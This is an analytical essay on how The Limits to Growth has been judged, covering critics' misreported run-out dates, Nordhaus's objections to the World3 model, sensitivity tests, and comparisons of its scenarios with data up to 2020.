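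|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 | 1981 |
| Mercury | 13 | 13 | 41 | 1985 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 | 1987 |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 | 50 | 1990 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 | 1992 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 | 1993 |
| Lead | 26 | 21 | 64 | 1993 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 22 | 49 | 1993 |

Bailey evidently got his dates by adding the exponential index to 1972, though his date for natural gas is a year too early. He also repeated what looks like an error in the book, which gives mercury 13 years at both constant and growing use. Growing use always shortens the supply, and the formula gives about 11 years with growth. He mentioned the condition about growth but not the one about known reserves.

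Fifteen years later, in testimony to the US Congress, Bailey (2004) included both conditions but got the dates wrong. He said *The Limits to Growth* had projected that known supplies of zinc, gold, tin, copper, oil and natural gas would all run out in 1992. Table 4 gives these six resources lifetimes from 9 to 22 years, so they could not all run out in the same year.

Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish writer known for criticizing environmental pessimism, counted from 1970 instead. Lomborg (2012) wrote in *Environmental Alarmism, Then and Now* that the book predicted the world would run out of 12 of the 19 substances before 2012. These are exactly the 12 with an exponential index below 42 years. In the fivefold column, only gold and mercury would have run out by then. He did use that column for gold, writing that it might run out as early as 1979 and "would certainly do so by 1999". He added the word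 "certainly", since Meadows and colleagues never said that discoveries would stop at five times the known reserves.

In 2012 Lomborg still mentioned that the calculation assumed exponentially increasing demand. A year later, in *The limits to panic*, a column carried by Eco-Business, he omitted that assumption and wrote that the authors had "predicted" that the twelve commodities would run out before 2013. A column in the Portland Press Herald repeated his list in the same way, as twelve commodities that the modelers "said" would be gone.

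By then people had attributed much more extreme claims to the book. Donella Meadows (2012), in a column she first published in 1995, quotes the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that the book's thesis was that modern society would perish by the 1980s. She had once asked Gregg Easterbrook, a journalist who repeated the story about oil, how to stop it from spreading. He told her that journalists looked things up in a database of past articles, so each repetition made the story look better supported. Turner found that even the United Nations Environment Programme wrote in 2002 that the book had concluded the world would collapse by 2000.

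### How well the rebuttals hold up

The main rebuttal is sound. Table 4 shows what would follow from steady growth and fixed reserves, but the rest of the book uses different assumptions. In the standard run, about 95 percent of the resources of 1900 remained in 1970. If Meadows and colleagues had expected oil, copper and zinc to run out by 1992, they could hardly have presented a scenario in which industry keeps growing into the twenty-first century.

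Turner complained in 2008 that Lomborg and others had picked the exponential index and ignored the fivefold column beside it. That rebuttal has also weakened with time. Counted from 1970, the fivefold dates for copper, natural gas, oil and zinc fell between 2018 and 2020, and the date for aluminium fell in 2025. Including gold, mercury and silver, the dates for eight of the nineteen resources have passed, and the world has not run out of any of them. A defender who relied on the more generous column would now have to admit that this column was wrong too, so the defence has to rest on the conditions attached to the dates.

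For copper, neither condition held. Lomborg puts the known reserves in 1970 at 280 million tons. By 2012 miners had produced about 400 million tons, and reserves had risen to almost 700 million. If use had grown by 4.6 percent a year, miners would have had to produce more than 900 million tons over the same period. So copper lasted partly because demand grew more slowly and partly because people found more of it. Gold lasted much more because of discovery. The gold mined since 1970 and the reserves left in 2012 together came to twelve times the 1970 reserves, far more than even the five times assumed in the fivefold column.

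Defenders also go too far when they say the table was only an illustration. Meadows and colleagues called the exponential index the "probable lifetime" of a resource if growth continued, and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the present rate of growth. They also used the table as evidence about the real world. When they assumed a 250-year supply for the standard run, they cited the static indices, most of which are far shorter, to show that the assumption was optimistic. But if known reserves are a poor guide to how much people will eventually be able to extract, they can't show that 250 years was generous. Critics would have had a better case if they had attacked this use of the table instead of inventing run-out dates.

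The book's forecast about minerals concerns their cost. Meadows and colleagues wrote that, given current use and its projected growth, most of the important nonrenewable resources would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years, or around 2070. They expected this regardless of new discoveries, inventions, substitution or recycling, as long as demand kept growing exponentially. They saw early signs in the price of mercury, which had risen 500 percent in 20 years, and the price of lead, which had risen 300 percent in 30.

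Mercury turned out to be a poor example. Manufacturers replaced it in batteries, dental fillings and thermometers, and by 2000, Lomborg reports, its price had fallen by 90 percent. He also recounts a 1980 bet between the economist Julian Simon and three scientists, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicists John Harte and John Holdren. The scientists chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten and bet that the metals' prices would rise over ten years, but all five fell. None of the three had written *The Limits to Growth*, though they too expected scarcity.

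These falling prices count against the idea that costs were already climbing around 1970, but they are much weaker evidence about 2070. Extraction costs in World3 rise only late, so cheap minerals in the 1980s and 1990s fit the standard run as well as they fit Simon's optimism, and the forecast is still unresolved.

### Did the publicity promise more?

Defenders usually reply to Lomborg that the book disclaims exact predictions and leaves its dates vague. Lomborg calls this "sophistry". He argues that the way people presented and understood the book showed that it made clear predictions, including that many resources would soon run out. This is a reasonable kind of argument, because someone who qualifies a warning in the text but publicizes it more forcefully should not be judged only on the qualifications.

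The book came out with "great fanfare" at a conference at the Smithsonian Institution, Bailey recalls in Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*. One endorsement on the back cover said that if the book did not blow every reader's mind, "the earth is kaput". *Time* magazine illustrated its story with cold furnaces in Pittsburgh and plague survivors farming the freeways of Los Angeles. The introduction opened with a warning from U Thant, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, that the world had perhaps ten years left to bring its problems under control. In its commentary, the Club of Rome's executive committee demanded a significant change of direction "during this decade".

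None of this gives a date for running out of anything. The ten years were a deadline for action, and because the effects of growth arrive late in World3, a deadline in the 1970s is compatible with a collapse in the 2030s. The only date the same back cover gave for the end of growth was around 2100, which is hard to mistake for 1992, although a hurried reader could easily confuse the deadline with the collapse. The publicity does support the milder complaint that its tone was more certain and urgent than the model justified.

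The oil crises of the 1970s probably did more than the publicity to make people think the predicted disaster was due early. The cheap oil of the later 1980s seemed to refute the prediction for anyone who had taken the 1973 oil shock as the start of that disaster.

### Can a book that disclaims prediction be wrong?

Some of the book's authors, by contrast, denied that it had predicted anything. One of them wrote in *Futures Terrible and Terrific*, a January 1989 article in the Los Angeles Times, that the book's predictions were not coming true "because the book contained no predictions". According to the article, the book had shown twelve possible futures, and people were free to choose among them. Yet the article also calls endless expansion of the human economy physically impossible, which amounts to predicting that growth will end.

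Donella Meadows was more careful, writing that the book made "no absolute predictions", only "if, then" statements, some pessimistic and some very optimistic. That is accurate for the scenarios and a fair answer to Easterbrook, though if-then statements can still be wrong. Later in the same column, she said the book's point was that the world economy "is likely to overshoot" environmental limits, and she attached no condition to this. Under the IPCC's rule, a projection becomes a prediction once someone calls it most likely, so her summary comes close to a prediction.

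Calling all twelve futures possible also hides how differently *The Limits to Growth* treated them in 1972. The book called collapse the most probable result of continued growth. It also said that later revisions of the model would probably not change its broad conclusions substantially. So the disclaimers cover the individual curves but not the conclusions drawn from all the runs together.

Turner quotes a 2000 paper in which Jørgen Randers wrote that the standard run had proved to be "a good description of actual developments this far". Randers was treating the scenario as something events can confirm. Anyone who does so must also accept that events could show it to be wrong.

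By 2012 two of the authors were making outright predictions. In Scientific American's *Apocalypse Soon*, Randers forecast that world population would peak at about eight billion near 2040 and that climate change would become devastating after mid-century. The population forecast already looks too low, since world population has passed eight billion and is still rising.

Dennis Meadows told Scientific American, "I see collapse happening already," and pointed to falling food per person, scarcer energy and depleted groundwater. The magazine reported that he considered collapse all but inevitable and the model's sustainable paths out of reach. He had dropped the book's condition because he thought people had already failed to meet it. This makes his claim easier to refute than the book's, but he gave no date and said that the form of the collapse would be too complex for any model to predict.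 He also used "collapse" more loosely than the book had. Of his three signs, only falling food per person is part of collapse in World3, and Lomborg, writing the same year, reported that the calories available per person had risen by more than 25 percent in four decades.

These later statements should count for or against the people who made them, as of the date they made them. They don't make the 1972 book a prediction that collapse would be under way by 2012, but they do make it harder for its authors to say that they never made predictions.

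Reading the book is enough to show that it did not predict empty mines and oil wells by the 1990s, but that it did make definite claims. Reading it cannot show whether continued growth would lead to collapse, because the book's argument for that depends on the equations of World3. Those equations assume a fixed stock of resources, which Table 4 was meant to make look generous.

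## Verdicts from the model: does collapse follow from the assumptions?

Readers can check the reasoning behind a conditional warning before its deadline. *The Limits to Growth* argued that collapse follows from continued growth. If it does not follow, the argument has already failed, whatever the world economy does in 2050.

Critics accept that World3 turns growth into collapse, since anyone can run it and see, but they dispute whether its equations describe a world in which present trends continue. The equations assume a fixed stock of resources and no steady improvement in technology, and neither assumption is stated in the warning's "if" clause. Technology improved throughout the seventy years before 1970, so a run without further improvement arguably does not continue past trends.

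### Nordhaus's objections of 1973

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, published the best-known attack in 1973. It targeted Jay Forrester's *World Dynamics* (1971), which describes World2, the smaller model that the MIT team expanded into World3. The equations of World3 were not yet generally available. *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974) contains interviews in which Nordhaus explains his objections and Forrester answers them.

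Nordhaus's first complaint was about evidence. Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), an essay by the chemist Ugo Bardi, quotes him as writing that "not a single relationship or variable" in World2 came from data or empirical studies. Bardi, who defends the book, replies that the modelers chose their constants to match history, and that Newton also guessed his law of gravitation before fitting it to the planets. The comparison makes World2 look better supported than it was, because astronomers could test Newton's law on many planets, while Forrester had only one world, whose seventy years of growth many other models could also match. But Nordhaus's charge was too strong, and in 1992 he acknowledged that the World3 team had made some attempt to fit equations to data.

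Nordhaus's main example was population. He said Forrester assumed that population grows faster as people become richer, when almost every study had found the opposite. Forrester replied that Nordhaus had taken a single equation, held food, crowding and pollution constant, and compared the result with real countries where all three had changed. According to Resilience, birth rates in a run of the full model roughly matched the historical pattern. Whoever was right about World2, the objection does not apply to World3, where birth rates fall as incomes rise.

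The lack of prices is a problem for both models. Nordhaus told Oltmans that when resources run short in World2, prices do not rise, firms do not economize or recycle, and people behave like "dumb lemmings". In a real economy, a higher copper price gives firms a reason to find a substitute. He later gave the example of optical fibre, which is made from abundant silicon and replaced copper wire.

Forrester told Oltmans that prices create no ore and only determine who gets what remains. He added that both models already include the effort of working poorer deposits, though not in money terms, and that this effort lowers living standards whatever happens to prices. This answers half of the objection. In World3, capital does move into mining as extraction gets harder, but nobody responds by switching to other materials, which was the response Nordhaus stressed.

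The modelers had a better argument, which was that society might respond too late. Forrester quoted another Yale economist, Henry Wallich, who doubted that prices would reflect future shortages early enough. Meadows and colleagues warned that a society that waits until the limits are unmistakable will have waited too long. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Tomorrow a Call for Limited Growth* divides the delay into three stages: the consequences of an action take time to appear, people take more time to agree that they are bad, and an effective response takes longer still.

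This matters less when someone owns what is running out. The owner of a copper deposit who expects a shortage can hold the ore back to sell later, which raises the price early. Nobody can do this with clean air, because nobody owns the atmosphere. Nordhaus agreed that prices had failed there and that any remedy would have to be political. The argument from delay is therefore stronger for the doubled-resources run, in which pollution causes the collapse, than for the standard run.

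The deepest dispute was about technology. Economists had found that output per unit of combined labour, capital, land and resources had risen by 1.5 to 3 percent a year for a century. Nordhaus objected that Forrester had set this improvement to zero. Forrester was surprised that anyone thought he had forgotten technology. He said *World Dynamics* counts scientific research and education as part of capital because knowledge builds on earlier knowledge and decays unless each generation learns it again.

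That is a defensible simplification, but it leaves out the kind of technology that matters most here. Forrester told Oltmans that the combined stock of capital and knowledge does three things in World2: it raises living standards, speeds up capital accumulation and increases harvests. None of these reduces the resources used or pollution produced per unit of output, so more knowledge in World2 makes people richer and depletes resources sooner.

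### When better technology removes the resource limit

A short calculation shows how much depends on this omission. Suppose that output grows at a rate g while the resources needed per unit of output fall at a rate d. Yearly resource use then changes at the rate g − d. With that rate in the earlier formula for a stock under growing use, a supply of S years at today's rate lasts

ln(1 + (g − d)S)/(g − d) years

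If d exceeds g by at least 1/S, the stock never runs out, because yearly use shrinks so quickly that total future use, which equals today's yearly use divided by (d − g), is no more than the stock. The table assumes output grows by 4 percent a year.

| Yearly fall in resource use per unit of output | A 250-year supply lasts | A 500-year supply lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 years | 76 years |
| 2% | 90 years | 120 years |
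| 3% | 125 years | 179 years |
| 4% | 250 years | 500 years |
| 4.4% | forever | forever |

With the original stock, saving 2 percent a year adds 30 years, nearly twice as many as doubling the stock, and saving 4.4 percent a year removes the limit.

Forrester's point about cost means that resource use per unit of output has to fall slightly faster. In World3, extraction becomes expensive once about half of the original resource has gone, so an economy can avoid the expense only if its total future use stays within the cheaper half. With 4 percent growth and a 250-year supply, resource use per unit of output would have to fall by about 4.8 percent a year. That is a demanding rate, and the productivity figures Nordhaus cited do not show that it is possible, because they measure savings on all inputs together. If output grows by only 2 percent a year, a fall of 2.8 percent a year is enough.

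The saving also has to continue for as long as growth does. If every car or house needs some minimum of material, d eventually falls toward zero and the limit returns, unless growth shifts to things that need hardly any material.

Meadows and colleagues could reply that they had added technology and that their model still collapsed before 2100. Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, quotes their conclusion that technology can "relieve the symptoms of a problem without affecting the underlying causes". But in their runs they added each improvement as a single step, such as doubling farm yields or cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter. If output grows 4 percent a year, it quadruples in 35 years and pollution returns to its original level. Exponential growth eventually outweighs any one-time improvement, so these runs could not show whether it would also outweigh continuing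 improvement.

In *Models of Doom* (1973), edited by Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda and Keith Pavitt, a University of Sussex group added steady progress in resources, pollution control and farming to the model. Collapse receded for as long as the progress continued. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) calls the book the most carefully argued rebuttal of *The Limits to Growth*. The result shows that collapse in the model depends on assuming that such progress will not continue, but it does not show that it will. A century of steady improvement is also a guess, since the Sussex group had no more evidence about the twenty-first century than the MIT team did.

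The group also ran the models over years before 1900, and the results did not match history. This counts against the modelers' claim to have captured the basic behaviour of the world system, but less than it appears to. Few countries measured their capital or pollution in the nineteenth century, so the starting values are rough. Running such a model backwards also magnifies errors. For example, an error in the number of machines shrinks as the model runs forward, because machines wear out, but grows as it runs backwards.

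The Sussex critics took the work seriously. Hecox reports that Freeman called it one of the most original and ambitious in social science. Cole examined the models' data in detail, whereas Nordhaus had claimed there were none.

### How much progress would be enough

In 1992 Meadows, Meadows and Randers, three of the original team, published an update, *Beyond the Limits*, whose summary begins by restating the 1972 conclusions. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, complained that the new version of World3 had the same plot as the old one and still ruled out continuing technical progress. This time he built a small growth model to find out how much progress it would take to prevent decline.

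His model has a fixed amount of land, and machinery that grows in proportion to output. People use up 0.5 percent of the remaining resources each year, so the yearly supply shrinks by 0.5 percent. Let h be the rate of technical progress, n the growth of population and m the yearly fall in resource supply. The shares of labour, capital and resources in output are a, k and b. Then

growth of output per person = [h − (1 − a − k)n − bm]/(1 − k)

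Nordhaus set a at 0.6, k at 0.2 and b at 0.1, with population growing by 1 percent a year. The drag from population growth on fixed land is 0.2 × 1 percent, or 0.2 percent, and the drag from depletion is 0.1 × 0.5 percent, or 0.05 percent. Incomes keep rising if progress exceeds the total of 0.25 percent a year. Progress in rich countries had been 1 to 2 percent a year. With no progress, income per person shrinks by 0.3 percent a year, and with 1 percent progress it grows by 0.9 percent.

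So living standards decline forever if progress is just below 0.25 percent and rise forever if it is just above. A modeler who assumes either zero progress or lasting progress of 1 percent has therefore decided the long-run outcome in advance.

Nordhaus's optimistic result also depends on how easily people can replace resources with labour and machinery. His formula allows them to do so without limit, so output can keep growing on an ever smaller supply of resources. If each unit of output instead needs a minimum amount of resources that technology doesn't lower, output must eventually shrink as fast as the supply, however much machinery people add. Nordhaus calls this a "lethal condition" and lists three others: farmland that nothing can replace, population that grows with income until everyone is at subsistence level, and pollution that rises in step with output. He thought World3 met all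 four, although the population condition fits it poorly.

The pessimists' case is strongest on the pollution condition. Suppose each unit of output adds v tonnes of a pollutant, nature removes a fraction α of the accumulated stock each year, and disaster follows if the stock passes P*. The stock stops growing when additions equal removals, so the largest output the world can sustain is αP*/v. Nordhaus applied this to carbon dioxide, with a doubling of its concentration as the threshold. He calculated that the world could safely emit about 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, when it was already emitting 6 billion. Without cleaner technology, output could have grown by only a quarter. The example shows that general technical progress is not always enough, since more efficient factories would not have raised this limit unless they also emitted less per unit of output. Nordhaus stressed, however,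 that nobody had shown the assumptions to be realistic.

To gauge the real drag on growth, Nordhaus added up estimates for fuels, minerals, land, local pollution and global warming. Together, these would cut growth by 0.31 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2050, leaving world output in 2050 about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise be. Half of the drag came from fuels, an estimate he took from an energy model he had built himself. These figures are projections too, and nobody can fully check them before 2050.

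His evidence about the past was more solid but mixed. Relative to wages, coal and oil became five to six and a half times cheaper between 1880 and 1970, which suggests that technology was well ahead of depletion. After 1970 they stopped getting cheaper, and the prices of most other resources he examined also levelled off or rose.

### Changing the numbers by ten percent

World3 contains more than 400 constants and starting values, according to American Scientist, and its makers published no statistical analysis of the errors in them. They also had to make choices with little evidence either way. For example, health care, food, pollution and crowding all affect life expectancy in the model, and the modelers multiplied the four effects. If they had added them, a total loss of health care would have shortened lives only by the years that health care had provided. Multiplying sends life expectancy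 toward zero, so the modelers set a minimum of 20 years.

In 1976 Pieter Vermeulen and D. de Jongh tested how much the Limits to Growth model's results depend on its parameters. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) describes their method. They changed one parameter at a time by a small percentage to find the most sensitive ones, then changed several together by 10 percent. The sensitive ones included three about births and deaths, three about farmland, and three about industry: the capital needed per unit of output, the average life of that capital, and the share of output that people consume instead of investing.

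Vermeulen and de Jongh averted the model's population collapse by changing three parameters by 10 percent each in 1975. Heath and colleagues do not say which combination of changes averted it, but they list two that change only the industrial parameters. One raises the capital needed and the share consumed and shortens the life of capital, and the other does the reverse. In further runs, Vermeulen and de Jongh also changed the length of people's reproductive lives and the family size they wanted.

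Changes this small can matter so much because, in the simplified equation for industrial capital given earlier, growth is investment minus wear, s(1 − f)/c − 1/L, and the two terms are of similar size. In an illustrative case, people consume 43 percent of output, farms and services take 22 percent, and industry reinvests the remaining 35 percent. Extraction takes 5 percent of capital, each unit of output needs 3 units of capital, and capital lasts 14 years. Capital then grows by 3.9 percent a year. The first combination of changes lowers that growth to 0.9 percent, and the reverse combination raises it to 7.3 percent.

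The first combination is more likely to be the one that averted collapse, because it nearly stops industrial growth. If so, the result gives little support to the view that growth is safe, since the model avoids collapse through lower investment and slower growth, which is roughly what Meadows and colleagues recommended. The test does weaken their claim that changing the inputs could delay collapse but not prevent it. In 1977 M. E. Austin and T. R. Cottler drew a harsher conclusion, arguing that the output of a model this sensitive is of "little practical interest".

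Heath and colleagues later tested how often random errors in World3's parameters would change the result. They ran the model a million times, drawing every parameter at random from a range based on the quality of the original data. A parameter that rested on a single source, for example, got a standard deviation of 15 to 20 percent. The runs varied widely in size and timing. Within the middle 90 percent of runs, population in 2030 differed by up to 3.8 billion people. Yet more than 95 percent of the runs had nearly the same shape as the standard run, and few avoided a sharp decline.

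The two results are compatible. Vermeulen and de Jongh chose parameter changes that reinforced each other, and random errors seldom combine that way. If each of three parameters has a standard deviation of 10 percent, the chance that all three are off by at least 10 percent in the required directions is about 1 in 250. This assumes, as Heath and colleagues did, that the errors are independent. If the modelers consistently leaned toward pessimism, the errors would combine that way more often.

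The million runs support the distinction Meadows and colleagues drew between exact dates and general behaviour. They also show that the overall shape of World3's behaviour is fairly stable, which eases a worry Nordhaus raised in 1992. He showed that even a tiny model of births and harvests can fluctuate chaotically when its coefficients change slightly, and he doubted that anyone understood how World3 would behave.

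But 95 percent is not the probability that continued growth ends in collapse. All million runs use the same equations and assume no continuing technical progress, and varying the numbers cannot reveal a mistake that every run shares. Heath and colleagues point out that World3 also has no separate stock of renewable resources, which makes it almost certain to produce a collapse. The same problem applies to the earlier claim by Meadows, Meadows and Randers in *Beyond the Limits* that collapse was by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs.

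### What the model's critics did not show

World3 does not justify the claim by Meadows and colleagues that growth would "certainly" stop within a century. Collapse follows from continued growth only if one also assumes that technology stops improving or improves too slowly, and they did not establish that assumption.

This removes a reason to think that P(outcome | condition) is high, but it does not show that the probability is low. A reader who expected collapse only because of World3 should go back to what they believed before. Any separate evidence, about the climate for instance, is unaffected.

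Nordhaus accepted this. He wrote that critics would have gone too far had they claimed that the pessimistic scenario could not happen, and that a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". He was conceding much of what Forrester had said about prices eighteen years earlier. Gordon's *Limits to the Growth Debate* (1976) took a similar position, calling ultimate limits to growth incontrovertible and imminent ones "unproven and unprovable". "Unprovable" is too strong, because people can measure how fast resource use per unit of output is falling and compare that with how fast output is growing.

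Nordhaus has sometimes mixed criticism of the model with claims about whether its forecast came true. In a 2024 memoir, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Nordhaus Reflects on Technology and Climate Change* (2024), he wrote that history "was not kind to the predictions" of these studies. But fifty years earlier, he had told Oltmans that the MIT researchers expected living standards to be lower than in the 1970s by 2050, and catastrophe by 2070. Neither date had arrived when he wrote the memoir. In the same passage of the memoir, he called whether technology will outpace depletion the "quadrillion-dollar question."

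## Verdicts from data: comparing the world with the 1972 scenarios

Another way to judge *The Limits to Growth* early is to compare its scenarios with data since 1970. Graham Turner, a physicist at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, did this in 2008 and found that the world was following the standard run, which ends in collapse. In 2020 Gaya Herrington, of the accounting firm KPMG, found that two other scenarios fitted better, only one of which ends in collapse. Both concluded that World3 had matched several decades of growth fairly well. That match is evidence of a coming collapse only if we would expect the data so far to look different in a world that wasn't heading for one.

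### Thirty years against three scenarios

Turner took his scenarios from the book's 1974 edition. Besides the standard run and the stabilized world, he used one called comprehensive technology. It assumes practically unlimited resources, 75 percent of materials recycled, pollution cut to a quarter of its 1970 value, doubled farm yields and birth control for everyone. In that edition it still ends in collapse, but late in the twenty-first century. Turner started his comparison in 1970 because the modelers had already fitted World3 to earlier years.

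He measured two gaps between model and data in the year 2000:

level difference = (model − data) / data

rate difference = (model's recent change − data's recent change) / data's recent change

He judged gaps of up to 20 percent in level and 50 percent in rate to be within the uncertainty of the data and the model. He also calculated a typical error for the whole period by squaring the gaps at five-year steps, averaging the squares, taking the square root and dividing by the average of the data.

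Some of World3's variables have no direct counterpart in official statistics, so Turner used stand-ins. For resources he counted only fossil fuels and treated metals as unlimited, a concession to the book's critics. Nobody knows how much fuel the ground originally held, so he used a low estimate of 60,000 exajoules and a high one of 150,000. For pollution he used the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide above its 1900 level, which he took to be 300 parts per million. He set most of the series equal to the model's values in 1970, so the comparison tests how they grew afterwards.

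The table gives the percentage by which each scenario was above or below the data in 2000.

| Variable | Data used | Standard run, level | Standard run, rate | Comprehensive technology, level | Stabilized world, level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | UN population figures | 0 | +25 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | UN birth rates | +15 | −15 | +5 | −30 |
| Death rate | UN death rates | +40 | +70 | −10 | 0 |
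| Services per person | Literacy, electricity use | −5 to +30 | +25 to +470 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 |
| Food per person | Calories supplied | −5 | −30 | +100 | +25 |
| Industrial output per person | UN production index | +5 | +10 | +35 | +10 |
| Resources remaining | Fossil fuels | −25 to −5 | +80 to +415 | 0 to +30 | −10 to +20 |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide | +15 | +80 | −55 | −55 |

The standard run clearly does best on level. Its typical error over the thirty years is below 20 percent for everything except the death rate. It does less well on rates, failing the rate test for deaths, resources and pollution. It passes both tests for population, births, food and industrial output. For services, the result depends on which stand-in is used.

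Resources and pollution end growth in World3, so these failures matter more than the others. Even with the low estimate of the original fuel supply, the standard run was using up its resources 80 percent faster than the real world in 2000. With the high estimate, it was using them up about five times as fast.

The perfect match for population is partly luck, because the model had too many births and too many deaths, and the two errors cancelled. Turner argued that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would spread through the model's many links and cause visible errors elsewhere, so the good overall fit gives the model "a degree of validation". This argument is reasonable, but the population figures show that errors can also cancel and go unnoticed.

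Turner's rejection of the other two scenarios is sound, but it shows only that their assumptions did not come true. Both assume sweeping changes in 1975 that never happened, such as a doubling of the world's farm yields or couples everywhere wanting two children. The mismatch with the data helps us judge whether the warning's condition held, but not whether World3 is right about what follows from that condition. Turner himself described the comparison as a test of the scenarios as much as of the model.

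He also left out the run with doubled resources. In World3, extraction takes the same small share of capital until about half of the resources are gone, so doubling them makes almost no difference before then. The data to 2000 would presumably have fitted the doubled-resources run about as well as the standard run, although in the doubled-resources run industry peaks nearly two decades later and the collapse has a different cause.

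### The updates of 2012 and 2014

Turner extended the comparison to 2010 in a 2012 article, and his 2014 paper draws heavily on it. The standard run still fitted best. Population was on course to peak somewhat higher than in the model, and carbon dioxide was rising somewhat more slowly. Food supply was growing only slightly faster than population.

Turner also thought that growth in industrial output per person was slowing in a way consistent with an approaching peak. In the standard run, this output falls steeply from about 2015, so he asked whether the 2008 financial crisis might be an early sign of collapse. His industrial data ended in 2007, too early to help answer this, so he relied instead on evidence that oil was becoming harder to extract and was yielding less energy for the energy spent getting it.

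A slowdown in output is also weak evidence of a coming peak, because output can slow in the same way before it levels off for good or picks up again.

### Herrington's four scenarios

Herrington first made her comparison in her Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), which she wrote under her earlier surname and Turner supervised. She had expected the standard run to fit best but reported that it did not. A revised version of the thesis appeared in the *Journal of Industrial Ecology* as *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021).

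She used the version of World3 from the book's 2004 update and added the doubled-resources run to Turner's three scenarios. In this version's comprehensive technology scenario, technology improves by up to 4 percent a year, much like the continuing progress that the Sussex group added to the model in 1973. The scenario no longer ends in collapse, though the cost of the technology eventually causes a moderate decline.

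She added human welfare and the ecological footprint to Turner's eight variables. She measured welfare with the UN's Human Development Index; the footprint is an estimate of how much of the planet's biological capacity people use. She also chose several new stand-ins, including plastic waste for pollution, investment in buildings and machinery for industrial output, and the shares of national income spent on health and education for services.

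Herrington kept Turner's measures and thresholds and added a points score. For each variable, the scenario closest to the data scored a point, provided that at least one stand-in passed every test. Tied scenarios each scored a point. No scenario scored for food or the footprint. Her published figures imply that all four scenarios scored for the death rate, pollution and resources. The last column leaves out those three variables.

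| Scenario | How it ends | Points | Points that separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse from scarce resources | 4 | 1 |
| Doubled resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 | 3 |
| Comprehensive technology | Moderate decline | 7 | 4 |
| Stabilized world | Population and welfare level off | 3 | 0 |

In the two leading scenarios, growth in industry, food and welfare stops within about a decade of 2020. The scenarios then diverge sharply, but the data barely distinguish them. Their one-point gap comes entirely from the welfare index. On that index, the technology scenario was 1 percent below the data and the doubled-resources run was 2 percent below. Their rates of change missed by 40 and 62 percent respectively, on opposite sides of the 50 percent line. Herrington warns that another year or two of data could reverse this.

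The different version of the model does not fully explain why the standard run stopped being the closest fit for the most variables, because this also happened when Branderhorst scored the 1972 scenarios against the newer data. The standard run was the closest fit for three variables and comprehensive technology for four, compared with six and three in Turner's 2014 paper. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023) suggests that slightly different choices in the comparison may also have contributed.

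In that rescoring, the 1972 standard run had 27 to 45 percent less of its resources left than the real world did, depending on the estimate. This is a serious miss because resource shortages cause the run's collapse. Jørgen Randers, one of the book's authors, had accepted by 2000 that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and expected pollution to end growth instead.

### What counts as a close fit

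Population is the easiest variable to work through, because the data are good. The UN estimated that there were 7.80 billion people in 2020, 415 million more than in 2015. Herrington's level difference for the comprehensive technology scenario is −5 percent, so the scenario had about 7.4 billion people. Its rate difference is −25 percent, so it added about 310 million people in those five years. By her thresholds this is a close fit, though a scenario could have been wrong by more than 1.5 billion people and still passed the test on level.

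A model with feedback loops for food, industry and pollution should forecast more accurately than a much simpler method. The table compares the four scenarios with two forecasts that anyone could have made in 1990. One extends a straight line through the populations of 1970 and 1990. The other, trend extrapolation, continues the 1990 growth rate of about 1.8 percent a year.

| Method | Population in 2020 | Level difference | Rate difference |
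|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7.8 billion | 0% | −2% |
| Trend extrapolation | 9.1 billion | +17% | +87% |
| Comprehensive technology | 7.4 billion | −5% | −25% |
| Doubled resources | 7.4 billion | −5% | −28% |
| Standard run | 7.3 billion | −6% | −42% |
| Stabilized world | 6.9 billion | −11% | −52% |

The straight line does better than all four scenarios on both measures. The comparison is a little unfair to World3, since I could have picked a simple method that does worse, such as trend extrapolation.

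 Even so, extrapolation passes the 20 percent test on level, so passing it says little about the feedback loops.

World3 does better on industry, where it beat trend extrapolation by a wide margin. Industrial production was growing by 7 percent a year around 1970, and at that rate it would have grown roughly eightfold by 2000. Actual growth was far slower, and the standard run's output per person came within 5 percent of the data. Turner was right to give the model credit for this.

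Industrial output also shows that a scenario can be close to the data in level while moving in the opposite direction. On the production index, Herrington's standard run was 11 percent too low in the last year of her data, and its rate difference was −107 percent. If real output per person is set at 100 for that year and had risen by 8 points in five years, output in the standard run stood at 89 and had fallen by about half a point. A reader who looks only at the level sees a good match and misses that output was already falling in the model while still rising in the world.

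The rate measure has a weakness too, since it can swing wildly. For investment in the doubled-resources run, the rate difference is 240 percent in Branderhorst's thesis and 5 percent in the later article, while the level difference moved only from 9 to 13 percent. The thesis also gave the doubled-resources and comprehensive technology runs a point for industrial output, although their rates on the production index missed by 64 and 62 percent, just over the limit.

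### Why the growth years cannot settle the question

The scenarios separate clearly only after about 2020. Until then, World3 produces nearly the same results for a world heading for a pollution crisis as for one where new technology will prevent a collapse. The comparison therefore does not settle the main dispute between the modelers and their critics, which was whether technology would keep improving fast enough.

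The parts of the model that cause collapse have also barely been tested. In the standard run, extraction costs start to rise steeply when half of the resource is left. Turner estimates that between 76 and 91 percent of the world's fossil fuel was still in the ground in 2000, so data up to then can't show whether real costs will rise as the model predicts.

The same is true of pollution. World3 assumes that pollution must reach 40 times its 1970 level before it shortens lives by 10 percent. On Turner's carbon dioxide scale, that would be more than 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's concentration. Branderhorst thinks the model greatly understates the harm from climate change, and she is probably right. If so, a close match between modelled pollution and carbon dioxide would be no reason to trust World3's projections of the damage.

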